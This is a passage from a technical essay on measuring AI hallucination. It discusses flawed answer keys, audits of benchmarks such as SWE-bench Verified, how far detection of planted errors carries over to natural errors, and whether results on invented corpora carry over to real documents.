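| 20% | 23.2% | 14% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 26% |
| 3% | 6.9% | 56% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 80% |
| 0.3% | 4.3% | 93% |

As models improve, they make fewer errors, but the answer key wrongly rejects about as many sound claims as before. If a model's true error rate falls from 3 to 1 per cent, a drop of two-thirds, the measured rate falls by only about a quarter. Testing on more claims doesn't help, because the key will reject the same kinds of sound claim again. An evaluator who reads the flagged claims to learn how the model fails will mostly find sound claims that the key wrongly rejected.

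The key may also be less accurate for some models than others, because how often it rejects sound claims depends on how a model writes. In Valjakka and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 under the stricter instructions rejected 66 per cent of the sound answers from Llama-3-8B, but 98 per cent of those from Mistral-7B. Suppose one model makes errors in 3 per cent of its claims and keeps close to the wording of the records, so the key rejects 4 per cent of its sound claims. Another makes errors in only 1 per cent but paraphrases and infers more, so the key rejects 6 per cent of its sound claims. Both will have a measured error rate of 6.9 per cent.

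The base-rate problem is common in practice. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored well. On eight of the fourteen benchmarks whose original and corrected versions they could compare, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from wrong answers in the key or badly written questions. In the three reading-comprehension tests, they removed 193 of 750 questions, often because a question had too many valid answers to list.

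Their results for program-generated questions are more encouraging for invented records. Three of the fifteen benchmarks consist of logic puzzles that a program wrote along with the answers. Vendrow and colleagues found no wrong answers among the 600 puzzles they sampled and removed only nine for bad wording, all from the same benchmark. Those nine still caused about a quarter of the models' errors on that benchmark, because the models made few other errors.

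### What audits of answer keys have found

Zhang and colleagues audited sixteen sets of questions about databases of real facts, whose answer keys are similar to the kind this method uses. They inspected more than 1,000 questions and judged an average of only 57 per cent to be correct. For WebQSP and CWQ, the two most widely used sets, the figures were 52 and 49 per cent. Some answers were of the wrong type, such as "2005" for where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others were incomplete, such as Lindsay Lohan as the only accepted answer to a question asking for an American actress with notable work in a film in which she also starred.

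Most of the samples had only 60 questions, so the percentages for individual sets could easily be off by ten points. The team also had some interest in finding faults, because it offers a replacement, which it rated 96 per cent correct. Someone who invents the records should do better than 57 per cent, since invented facts don't become outdated and their author can list all of them. But the author can still write a question as vague as the one about the actress, and checking that the query runs without errors won't reveal the problem.

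Seo and colleagues audited fact-checking benchmarks, in which a model decides whether a document supports a statement. They had four models judge 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. When any model disagreed with the official label, models ran three further checks on its reasoning. People then examined the 344 examples in which a model had given good reasons for a different verdict. The label was wrong in 117, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the model was plainly mistaken in only 68. Wrong labels made up at least 6.7 per cent of the 1,749 examples, and ambiguous examples at least 9.1 per cent.

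Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the models' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine, behind larger models it had seemed to beat. However, the procedure may have favoured those larger models, because it removed examples on which similar models had disagreed with the label. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking but kept some close relatives, such as OpenAI's o1.

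In other audits, errors in the key affected scores more than rankings. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical questions in which Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 answers and objected to 125. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three percentage points but changed their order only by breaking one tie. In the study of questions about images, corrections changed the order of four models on only two of the tests, and only by swapping neighbours. A faulty key can rank models quite well while greatly overstating how often they are wrong. The overstatement matters more in a hallucination test, because people want to know the error rate as well as which model is best.

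The clearest measurements come from coding. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and automated tests decide whether a model's solution is correct. Three experts reviewed each task before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks.

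In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected solutions that worked. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check fixes for two others. A key for Marant would be too narrow if it accepted only one form of her employer's name, and too wide if it required her dates of employment when the question asked only who employed her.

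The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16 per cent of the full 500. The best models were failing 19 per cent of the set at the time, so the remaining failures may have been due more to the tests than to the models. The 59.4 per cent rate covers only tasks that were hard for o3, and applying it to all 500 would overstate the problem.

Flawed tests can also reward models for having seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. Invented records offer some protection, because a model can't learn the mistakes in an answer key it has never seen.

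OpenAI at first recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of its 731 tasks are broken, some because their tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, but OpenAI considers only about 70 per cent sound, so the model must have passed many of the broken ones. The answer key therefore accepts some wrong solutions as well as rejecting some correct ones, and fixing only the wrongful rejections would make models look better than they are.

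### Checking the key

The easiest check is to score the source documents themselves, as if a model had written them. In documents made from templates, any claim the key rejects is a false alarm. If Marant's obituary and the other documents contain 2,000 claims and the key rejects 80, its false-alarm rate on this text is 4 per cent, and the 80 claims show which rules or fields are missing. If a language model wrote the documents, some of the rejected claims may misstate the record, and someone has to read them to find out. The rate for models' answers will probably be higher than 4 per cent, because answers contain more paraphrase and inference than documents written from the records.

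People should also answer a sample of the questions using only the documents. An author who knows that Dorvik is in the northern hemisphere may overlook that the documents never mention it, but a reader will notice when trying to work out the season. A sample of 300 questions with no errors would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong. If the sample includes extra questions that looked doubtful, the evaluator has to weight the results. In the first check for *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of conversational memory, 70 of the 100 questions had failed an earlier screening, and annotators judged 69 per cent of the answers correct. Weighting the results to match the released questions raised the estimate to 97.8 per cent.

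Where a program computes the answer, someone should also compare the question with the query. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes an audit in which annotators rated whether each question preserved the logic of its query. They chose "mostly" when small differences left the essential steps the same. The earlier query for the number of surveyors the Trust employed in 1960 would count someone who left that January. A reader might take the question to mean the number employed at the end of the year, so the evaluator would need to reword it.

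After the models have taken the test, people should review every disagreement between the key and the strongest models. *CRAG* (2024), a question-answering test, corrected 5 per cent of its answers after an audit, then changed another 2 per cent after rechecking those on which simple systems disagreed with the key. But reviewers shouldn't simply side with the models. In the medical audit, there were 94 questions on which no model matched the key and at least eight of the twelve agreed on a different answer. The auditor upheld an objection to the key for 59 of them, and on the other 35 the models had probably made the same mistake. The auditor was also a model, and the researchers have released its objections for clinicians to review.

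Reviewing only disagreements misses questions on which the models agree with a wrong key, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their error counts as a lower bound. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a test on long documents, has the same limitation because its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but that were scored as wrong. The error rate of the whole set is still unknown. Adding a random sample of agreements to the review would help estimate how many errors it missed. The medical audit did something similar by including 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, without telling the auditor which ones they were.

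Audits can introduce errors too. Vendrow and colleagues found that an expert in an earlier audit had changed a right answer to a wrong one. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports an initial count of 322 conflicts among repeated multiple-choice questions in another dataset. That count was based on the answers' letters, although the order of the options varied. Only one conflict remained when the text of the answers was compared.

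An evaluator should number each version of the key and record every change. MMLongBench-Doc-V2 includes such a record and the original file for comparison. It also lists about 95 disputed entries that its team left unchanged because they couldn't prove the key wrong. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) instead removed debatable answers from both the key and the models' output before scoring, so they counted neither for nor against a model.

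Invented records make the answer key easier to correct, because the evaluator can often fix a rule instead of individual answers. For example, once the program can calculate length of service, it can correct the verdict for Marant and every other employee of the Trust. The evaluator then has to rescore all the models with the new key, including those tested earlier, because scores from different versions aren't comparable.

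## Planted errors compared with the errors models make

A checker's sensitivity to planted errors can be used to correct a measured error rate for the checker's mistakes only if the checker is equally sensitive to natural errors, which a model makes by itself while summarising or answering questions. If it catches a smaller share of natural errors, the corrected rate will be too low. The evidence on whether the two sensitivities match is mixed. On image captions, several strong models scored more than four-fifths lower on real errors than on planted ones. On peer reviews, a detector trained only on planted errors caught every real error but also raised a great many false alarms.

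### Where the errors in a test come from

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort hallucination benchmarks by provenance, meaning how the wrong statements got into them:

- Natural benchmarks collect what models write in an ordinary task, and annotators look for errors afterwards. For Ilse Marant, an evaluator would ask for a summary of her documents and mark the mistakes.
- Semi-natural benchmarks keep the model's own errors but create conditions that make them more likely. One called PsiloQA withholds the context needed to answer its questions. An evaluator could similarly withhold the staff register and ask when Marant joined the Trust.
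- Synthetic benchmarks contain errors that someone created directly, for example by changing 1955 to 1957 in a correct biography.

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's cases, so it depends on which errors those cases contain. In a synthetic benchmark, the procedure that created the errors determines which ones appear, and Belikova and Rykov conclude that the score does not necessarily carry over to natural errors. Semi-natural benchmarks have a milder form of this problem, because they contain too many of the failures that their conditions provoke.

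If *q*ₖ is the share of errors that are of type *k*, and *s*ₖ is the checker's sensitivity for that type, its overall sensitivity is

*s* = Σ *q*ₖ*s*ₖ

The figures below are made up, but they show how much the mix can matter.

| Type of error | Share of it flagged | Share of planted errors | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped date or name | 95% | 40% | 15% |
| Negation | 95% | 30% | 5% |
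| Unsupported addition | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Details of two people merged | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| All errors | | 90% flagged | 67% flagged |

The checker's detection rate for each type of error is the same in both columns, yet its overall sensitivity drops from 0.90 on planted errors to 0.67 on the model's errors. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's claims are wrong and the checker also flags 8 per cent of sound claims. It will flag 13.9 per cent of all claims. An evaluator who corrects this figure using the sensitivity for planted errors will estimate an error rate of about 7 per cent, which understates the true rate by more than a quarter.

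### Early checkers trained on rule-made errors

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained FactCC, a checker for summaries, on errors made by rules. A program took sentences from news articles and swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or negated the statement. This produced a large training set without annotation. On real summaries, FactCC did better than checkers trained on general-purpose data about whether one text implies another. It still missed some errors that are hard to write as rules, including failures of common sense and mistakes that depended on several sentences together.

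FRANK, a 2021 collection of human-annotated summaries, has seven types of error, which Belikova and Rykov list. FactCC's name swaps resemble FRANK's entity errors, and its pronoun swaps resemble the coreference errors. But FRANK also has a type for information that isn't in the article, which FactCC's swaps can't produce because they take their replacements from the article. Goyal and Durrett (2021) found in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* that simple synthetic errors did not reflect the mistakes models made on XSum, a set of news articles with very short, freely worded summaries, and that training on human-labelled errors worked better.

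These checkers were small models trained on the planted errors. A current language model that checks text without such training isn't specifically tuned to swapped names, so its scores might carry over better to the errors models make.

### The same models on planted and real errors

In the most direct comparison available, results on planted errors don't carry over to the errors models make. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, had Gemini-3-Pro write captions averaging over 200 words for 1,000 images, including screenshots, charts, film frames and posters. Annotators corrected only the factual errors, so comparing the two versions shows which words were wrong. These captions make up the real set.

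For the planted set, Gemini-3-Flash inserted errors into the corrected captions. GPT-5.2 then looked for the errors without seeing the image. The team removed every error it caught, since a reader could find those from the text alone. Gemini-3-Flash used the results to plant better errors in a second round. The tested model receives the image and a caption and must mark the wrong words.

| Model | F1 on planted errors | F1 on real errors |
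|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Gemini-3-Pro may have done badly on the real set partly because it was checking its own captions and misread the images the same way twice. But the score of GPT-5.4, which comes from another company, fell just as steeply.

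The mix of errors did differ. The real captions had only one error about the camera (such as the angle of a shot) and eight about the scene, while the planted set had 92 and 86. But the mix can't explain the gap, because recall, the share of wrong words that a model marks, fell within each type that the results allow one to compare. These are the figures for Gemini-3-Pro-Preview:

| Type of error | Recall on planted errors | Recall on real errors |
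|---|---|---|
| Text in the image | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Material | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spatial relation | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Category of object | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Shape | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Number | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Recall on planted errors could not fall below 0.55, however an evaluator reweighted these seven types. The formula in the previous subsection assumed that a checker finds a given type of error equally well wherever it occurs. That assumption fails badly here, because a planted mistake about colour is easier to find than a natural one.

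Two features of the scoring may exaggerate the gap. About 37 per cent of the real captions contain no errors, and when errors are rarer, precision and therefore F1 fall even if a model is just as good at finding them. The boundaries of an error are also partly arbitrary. In an example that Belikova and Rykov construct, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on how finely the annotators mark errors and which metric the evaluator uses. On a different dataset, they also compared individual human annotators with the majority of the others and found an average character-level F1 of 0.65. Disagreement about boundaries can therefore lower F1 considerably, but it is unlikely to reduce it from 0.64 to 0.10.

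Filtering the planted errors to make them harder brought scores on them somewhat closer to scores on real errors. GPT-5.2's F1 on planted errors fell from 0.63 to 0.43 after two rounds of filtering, and a third round changed nothing. Its score on real errors was 0.05, so filtering closed about a third of the gap. GPT-5.2 also did the filtering, which should lower its own score more than other models' scores, but the proportion of the gap closed was much the same for a small Qwen model that wasn't used for filtering.

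Wang and colleagues say the gap arises because planted errors are local changes to a clean text, whereas real errors depend on how the model generated the text. In one of their examples, a caption for a screenshot of a Mac lists the Safari icon among those at the bottom of the screen, where it normally appears, but this screen doesn't have it. Most of the models checking the caption missed the error. They and the captioning model probably relied on where the icon usually appears instead of on the screenshot.

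A checker that compares dates with Marant's record is less vulnerable to this, because it rejects 1957 however plausible that year is. But a language model usually splits the text into claims and matches them to fields in the record, and a claim's plausibility can still affect those steps.

### How far the ranking carries over

Although the scores fell sharply, Wang and colleagues report that the models ranked in roughly the same order. The rank correlation between F1 on planted errors and F1 on real errors was 0.856, which they take as support for using planted errors to compare models cheaply.

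Model rankings on planted and real errors agree across the whole list, but much of that agreement comes from the gap between weak and strong models. Among the seven models that scored above 0.5 on planted errors, the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is just under 0.4, and seven models are too few to distinguish this from no correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 is also an exception, since it tied with GPT-5.4 on real errors although GPT-5.4 scored five times as high on planted ones. An evaluator could use planted errors to rule out very weak checkers but would need real errors to choose between two good ones.

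### When the wording reveals the label

Planted errors can also make a detector look good for the wrong reason. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) studies detectors that examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The hope is that these numbers differ when a model is about to state something false. The paper measures the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

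They argue that four of the six datasets they used give the answer away. In HaluEval, for example, it happens like this:

1. The dataset pairs each question with a correct answer and a false one that ChatGPT wrote.
2. The researchers put these answers into the prompt, so the model reads them instead of writing its own.
3. The false answers differ from the correct ones in wording as well as in truth.
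4. The activations reflect the words that the model has just read.
5. A detector can therefore learn to recognise the wording, and its score will look like success at detecting hallucination.

To see how much the wording reveals, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a baseline without access to the activations. It measures how similar the words of the false answer are to those of the reference answer, giving more weight to unusual words. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The comparison is slightly unfair to the detectors because the baseline always uses the reference answer. The baseline is a good control only where the detector could read that answer too.

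A more convincing test is to let the model write its own answers. On HaluEval, this lowered the AUROC of the DRIFT detector from 0.96 to 0.62, a loss of 0.34. The DRIFT paper claims that dataset construction inflates AUROC by up to 0.43 but doesn't show how that figure was calculated, so 0.34 is the better one to quote, though it comes from one detector on one dataset.

They then tested the methods on RAGTruth, a natural benchmark in which people annotated answers that models had written from retrieved passages. They report that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and that none was significantly better than chance. But their results table includes scores outside this range. One method, based on how much the activations vary across repeated answers, scored 0.78, and another scored 0.39.

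The sample is also small. If the test set was a fifth of the 500 examples, as described, a detector that guesses would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 95% of the time. Most of the results are in that range, so they can't be distinguished from guessing, but they don't rule out a weak signal. The 0.78 is well outside the range and should have been explained.

The RAGTruth results don't quite show that detectors trained on planted errors fail on natural ones. DRIFT scored 0.507 on RAGTruth after training on HaluEval and 0.437 after training on RAGTruth itself. Training on natural errors was no better, so DRIFT apparently extracted nothing useful from the activations for this task. DRIFT reached 0.91 on HaluBench, the other dataset that Hussain and Kantarcioglu class as freely generated, but their wording baseline scored 0.77 there, so the wording may also reveal some of that dataset's labels.

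None of these detectors compares an answer with its source, so their failure on RAGTruth doesn't mean a checker with Marant's record would fail. But revealing wording can help any kind of checker, as with the planted offers that began "Would you like".

### A detector that found every real error

The best evidence for transfer comes from peer review, where referees sometimes make false statements about the paper under review. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-32B insert errors into reviews of machine-learning papers, following instructions for 205 types of error, such as replacing the year of a citation. They then trained a detector, also based on Qwen3-32B, on altered and unaltered reviews from one conference, ICLR 2024.

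For the test on real reviews, two experts read 1,161 from another conference, NeurIPS 2024, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 reviewer errors. The detector flagged all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1 per cent.

What this means in practice depends on the unit of counting. Lin and colleagues write that the detector reduced the 1,161 reviews to 272 candidates, so they counted whole reviews. Of these 272, 20 contained a real error and 252 did not. The false-positive rate is then 252/1,141 = 22.1 per cent, which matches the published figure. The precision is

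20 / 272 = 7.4%

Someone using the detector would read about fourteen flagged reviews for each real error. Consistent with this, experts in a separate check confirmed 11 of 200 flags on authentic reviews, or 5.5 per cent. Some false alarms arose because the reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

The planted test for the same pair of conferences shows what changed:

| | Planted errors | Real errors |
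|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contain an error | about 50% | 1.7% |
| Reviews with an error that the detector flagged | 85% | 100% |
| Sound reviews that it flagged | about 13% | 22.1% |
| Flagged reviews that contained an error | 87% | 7.4% |

The two approximate figures follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Most of the fall in precision comes from the rarity of real errors, not from a failure of transfer. A detector with the same rates as in the planted test would have a precision of only about 10 per cent on reviews of which 1.7 per cent contain an error. The rest of the fall comes from the increase in the false-alarm rate from 13 to 22 per cent. That increase still matters, because an evaluator who relied on the planted rate would expect about 145 false alarms among the authentic reviews and get 252.

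Training on planted errors contributed little to the perfect score, because Qwen3-32B had already found 19 of the 20 errors before any training, with a false-positive rate of 29.5 per cent. After training, it found the remaining error and raised about 85 fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7, which was prompted but not trained on planted errors, found 17 of the 20 with a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent, or about three reviews. Its precision was therefore about 85 per cent, and for most purposes it would be the more useful detector.

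Twenty real errors are too few to show that a detector works equally well on planted and real ones. With all 20 detected, the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 83 to 100 per cent. This includes the 85 per cent rate on planted errors, so the detector might be much better on real errors or about the same. Estimating a sensitivity of 85 per cent to within five percentage points would take about 200 real errors. At 1.7 real errors per 100 reviews, experts would have to read more than 11,000 reviews to find them.

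The real errors were also made by people. A referee who skims a paper and overlooks a baseline makes a different kind of mistake from a model that invents a baseline, so the detector's success with human errors doesn't show that it would find a model's. Lin and colleagues warn that naturally occurring errors may involve more complex failures of reasoning than single-sentence edits can imitate.

### Edits to a sentence and errors in an account

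Suppose a correct biography states that Marant joined the Trust in 1955, aged 24, and left in 1979 after 24 years. If a program changes only the first date, to 1957, the biography still gives her age as 24 and her service as 24 years. The arithmetic no longer works, so a checker could find the error without looking at the record. A model that misread the year while writing would probably also change her age to 26 and her service to 22 years. Its biography would then contain three errors instead of one, but they would be consistent with one another.

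The evaluator can make the planted version more realistic by changing the date in a copy of Marant's record and regenerating the whole biography from the copy. The age and length of service will then follow from the wrong date, and the evaluator can still identify the errors using the original record. This works well for misread values, but it doesn't reproduce the errors a model makes by reporting what is usually present, such as an icon that is missing in this case, because the program that creates the errors draws values at random.

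The style of planted errors needs a separate control. When a language model edits only the false sentences, a detector may learn to recognise edited sentences rather than false ones. Lin and colleagues tested part of this by having two other models, from Mistral and Meta, insert the errors. Their detector's F1 changed by only one or two percentage points on average, so it wasn't relying on one model's style. But in every version, a model had edited the false sentences and left the sound ones as people had written them, so the detector could still have recognised the edits by stylistic features common to all three models.

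A stronger control is to have the same model reword true sentences without changing their meaning. If the detector flags "Marant entered the Trust's service in 1955" much more often than the original sentence, it is reacting to the rewording. Lin and colleagues' pipeline produces some such sentences by accident, when an attempt to insert an error leaves the meaning unchanged. They discard these sentences but could have kept them as controls.

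Invented records can also provide natural errors, because inventing the documents doesn't require planting the errors. If a model summarises a thousand sets of documents about people like Marant, some of its summaries will contain mistakes that nobody planted, and the records help to identify them. These mistakes come from a model doing the task, so they avoid the problems of local edits and traceable style. Someone still has to read a sample of the summaries in full, including the claims that the checker accepted, because otherwise the test will include only the natural errors that the checker can already find.

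## Whether results on invented corpora carry over to real ones

A checker that catches planted errors may miss natural ones, and the test results of the models themselves may also fail to carry over to real records. If a model correctly answers 90 per cent of questions about the Harrow Canal Trust's invented files, an evaluator might hope that it will score about the same on a real company's archive. A more modest hope is that models will rank in the same order on both. A developer might instead hope that training a model on invented files will make it better at using real ones.

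Any of these hopes can fail without the others failing. If every model lost 20 points on real documents, the scores wouldn't carry over but the ranking would. Training on invented documents might also help a model with real ones, even if its score on the invented documents predicted little about how well it handles real ones.

### What recognising the names is worth

Scores on invented documents are hard to carry over to real ones because a model may already know a good deal about the people in a real document. To measure this advantage, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, built two versions of one corpus. They took about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones of the same kind. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale.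 They had a language model write 6,290 articles using the invented names, then produced a second version with the real names. Apart from the names, the two versions have the same sentences and the same 1,200 questions, each of which combines two to four facts.

If *P*_R is a model's score with the real names and *P*_S its score with the invented ones, the knowledge advantage gap is

KA = *P*_R − *P*_S

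The size of the gap depended on how the six models in the experiment received the articles. The scores are F1, here based on the words a model's answer shares with the correct one.

- Without any articles, models scored about 20 with real names and almost zero with invented ones, so the gap was about 20 points.
- When the system retrieved articles once before answering, scores rose in both versions but the gap widened, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.
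- When the system alternated between reasoning and retrieval, the gap was 5.2 points smaller than without articles for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 points smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash.
- When models received ten articles that included all the ones they needed, they scored as well or better with the invented names.

Real names therefore helped models find the right articles more than read them. The retriever found fewer of the relevant articles when the names were invented, and it too relied on a language model, GPT-5-mini, to index the articles. Gu and colleagues suggest that models do slightly better with invented names in the last condition because they have no memories to distract them from the text.

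In a second task, models had to get from one article to another by following links, and they used outside knowledge to choose which links to follow. One model, looking for the article on the Brussels metropolitan area, reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When models could see only the links, GPT-5-mini mentioned something from outside the visited pages in 48 per cent of its steps and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 60 per cent. No model could use outside knowledge in this way with invented names. Showing the text of the pages as well narrowed the gap in success rates between real and invented corpora by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini, but did not close it.

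The gap between scores on the two versions measures only the value of recognising names. A model wrote both versions, so even the one with real names isn't a collection of real documents. Real archives also have misprints, contradictions, outdated pages and missing facts, and the gap doesn't include their effects. An evaluator therefore can't predict a score on real documents by adding the gap to a score on invented ones.

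Results on an invented corpus may carry over better to a private archive than to an encyclopedia, because a model's training data will contain much less about the staff of a small canal company than about the people in Wikipedia. The SynthWorlds experiments don't test this.

### Rankings under different questions

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every pair of systems. If *C* is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order, *D* is the number they put in opposite orders and there are no ties, then

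τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for fully reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Four systems make six pairs, so if two tests disagree only about the order of two adjacent systems, τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) used this measure in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* to compare questions from people with questions written by GPT-4o. They tested systems in which a retriever finds passages and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. Two of their four datasets used Wikipedia and two used product documents from the software company Pega. Each dataset had about 100 questions of each kind.

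They first kept the generator fixed and tried four retriever settings, which differed in how many passages they returned and how relevant a passage had to be. Averaged over the datasets, τ was 0.84 when they scored the answers by BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and 0.67 for both ROUGE-L and similarity of meaning. With four settings, two unrelated rankings would give a τ of 0.67 or more one time in six, so a τ that high on one dataset would be weak evidence. An average that high over four independent datasets would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

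This is good evidence that the rankings agree, but the rankings were also easy to get right. Settings that returned more passages mostly scored higher with both kinds of question, so much of the agreement may come from one passage often being too few. Agreement almost vanished (τ = 0.08) on context precision, which measures whether the relevant passages come near the top of the results. The top passage usually contained the answer to GPT-4o's questions, whereas people's questions often needed more than one passage.

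The rankings agreed much less when van Elburg and colleagues kept the retriever fixed and compared five generators. On several combinations of dataset and measure, τ was low or even negative. They offer two explanations:

- The questions set different tasks. A person asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, to which the answer depends on the year, while GPT-4o asked which award Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. Specific questions leave less room for generators to answer differently.
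- GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions and reference answers, and was also one of the generators under test. The test may favour its style.

A preference for GPT-4o's reference answers can't fully explain why the rankings disagreed, because they also disagreed on two measures that don't use reference answers. The human datasets also had some model style, since the reference answers in both Pega datasets were a chatbot's answers that people had edited.

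### A slower retriever for no benefit

Synthetic questions can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong retriever, as Kucia and Gawlik (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* with a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university faculty. They had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and collected another 322 from 89 students by asking what they had recently needed to know. Gemini wrote full sentences, such as one asking what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?". The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8.

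The table gives the share of questions for which the right document was among the first five results. For the students, it covers only the 165 questions that a document in the collection could answer. Dense retrieval matches passages by meaning, and hybrid retrieval also matches keywords. ChromaDB and Qdrant are the databases that stored the documents.

| Retriever | Synthetic questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
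|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Dense, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

An evaluator with only the synthetic questions would choose hybrid retrieval, which takes eight times as long as the fastest option and does no better on the students' questions. But most of that extra time comes from changing the database. Within Qdrant, hybrid retrieval takes 1.7 times as long as dense retrieval.

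The difference between 54.5 and 52.7 per cent is three questions out of 165, so a tie is a better description than Kucia and Gawlik's claim that the ranking inverts. The drop of about 30 points or more in every row is much clearer. The smaller number of student questions doesn't explain the drop, because the hybrid retriever scored at least 82.4 per cent on each of 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions.

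The students' questions also concentrated on a few documents, and the academic calendar alone was the source for a quarter of the questions that had one. A program that always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5 per cent on them, as high as the best retriever, but 23.3 per cent on the synthetic questions. No single document answered the other 157 student questions, often because they needed live or personal information, and the synthetic set had no questions of this kind. Survey answers may be shorter than what students would type into a chatbot, so the contrast in length could be somewhat exaggerated.

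Van Elburg's team and Kucia and Gawlik varied the questions but used real documents, so their results are only indirect evidence about invented documents. They are still relevant because questions that a program computes from records are usually specific and complete. "How many land surveyors did the Harrow Canal Trust employ in 1960?" is much more like Gemini's questions than the students'. An evaluator could make such a test more realistic by collecting questions from the intended users and matching their length, vagueness and topics.

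### Rankings on artificial documents

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which tested 59 models on long texts, gave an early warning about artificial documents. Developers at the time often relied on needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide an unrelated sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. Most models got perfect scores, so the test couldn't rank them, and the paper concluded that such tests don't reliably predict performance on practical tasks such as summarising legal documents. RULER, a harder artificial test, ranked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash above the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scores on answering questions from real Wikipedia passages predicted performance on practical tasks better.

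Some artificial tests do correlate well with practical tasks, and Yen and colleagues kept some of these in their benchmark. In one, the model has to find the value for a given key in a long list. Finding a hidden sentence is also much simpler than counting the Trust's surveyors across a hundred documents, so the poor record of needle tests is weak evidence about tests built from connected records.

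Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) provide newer and more direct evidence in *PhantomEnvironments*, although they published their scores for another purpose. They tested four small models, each before and after training in fictional worlds, on SynthWorlds with invented names and on several sets of questions about real Wikipedia text. The eight model versions form 28 pairs. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how often each real benchmark ranked a pair in the opposite order from the invented-name test.

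| Benchmark with real text | Pairs in the opposite order | τ |
|---|---|---|
| FRAMES | 0 of 28 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 1 of 28 | 0.93 |
| MuSiQue | 1 of 28 | 0.93 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 3 of 28 | 0.79 |

These correlations are high, but 16 of the 28 pairs compare a trained version with an untrained one, and the trained version always scored higher. The other 12 pairs still include between zero and three reversals. An invented corpus can therefore rank models much as real text does, at least for small models that differ clearly in ability. The results below, from training on real data, show where this does not hold.

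### Training in fictional worlds

Kabra and colleagues turned PhantomWiki, the generator of fictional communities, into a training ground for models that search. The training world had 1,000 people and about 55,000 questions. Training on each question went as follows:

1. The model received a question such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?" The questions chained up to seven relationships.
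2. It wrote a search query, and the retriever returned three articles.
3. It could search again, up to a limit of ten turns, before giving an answer.
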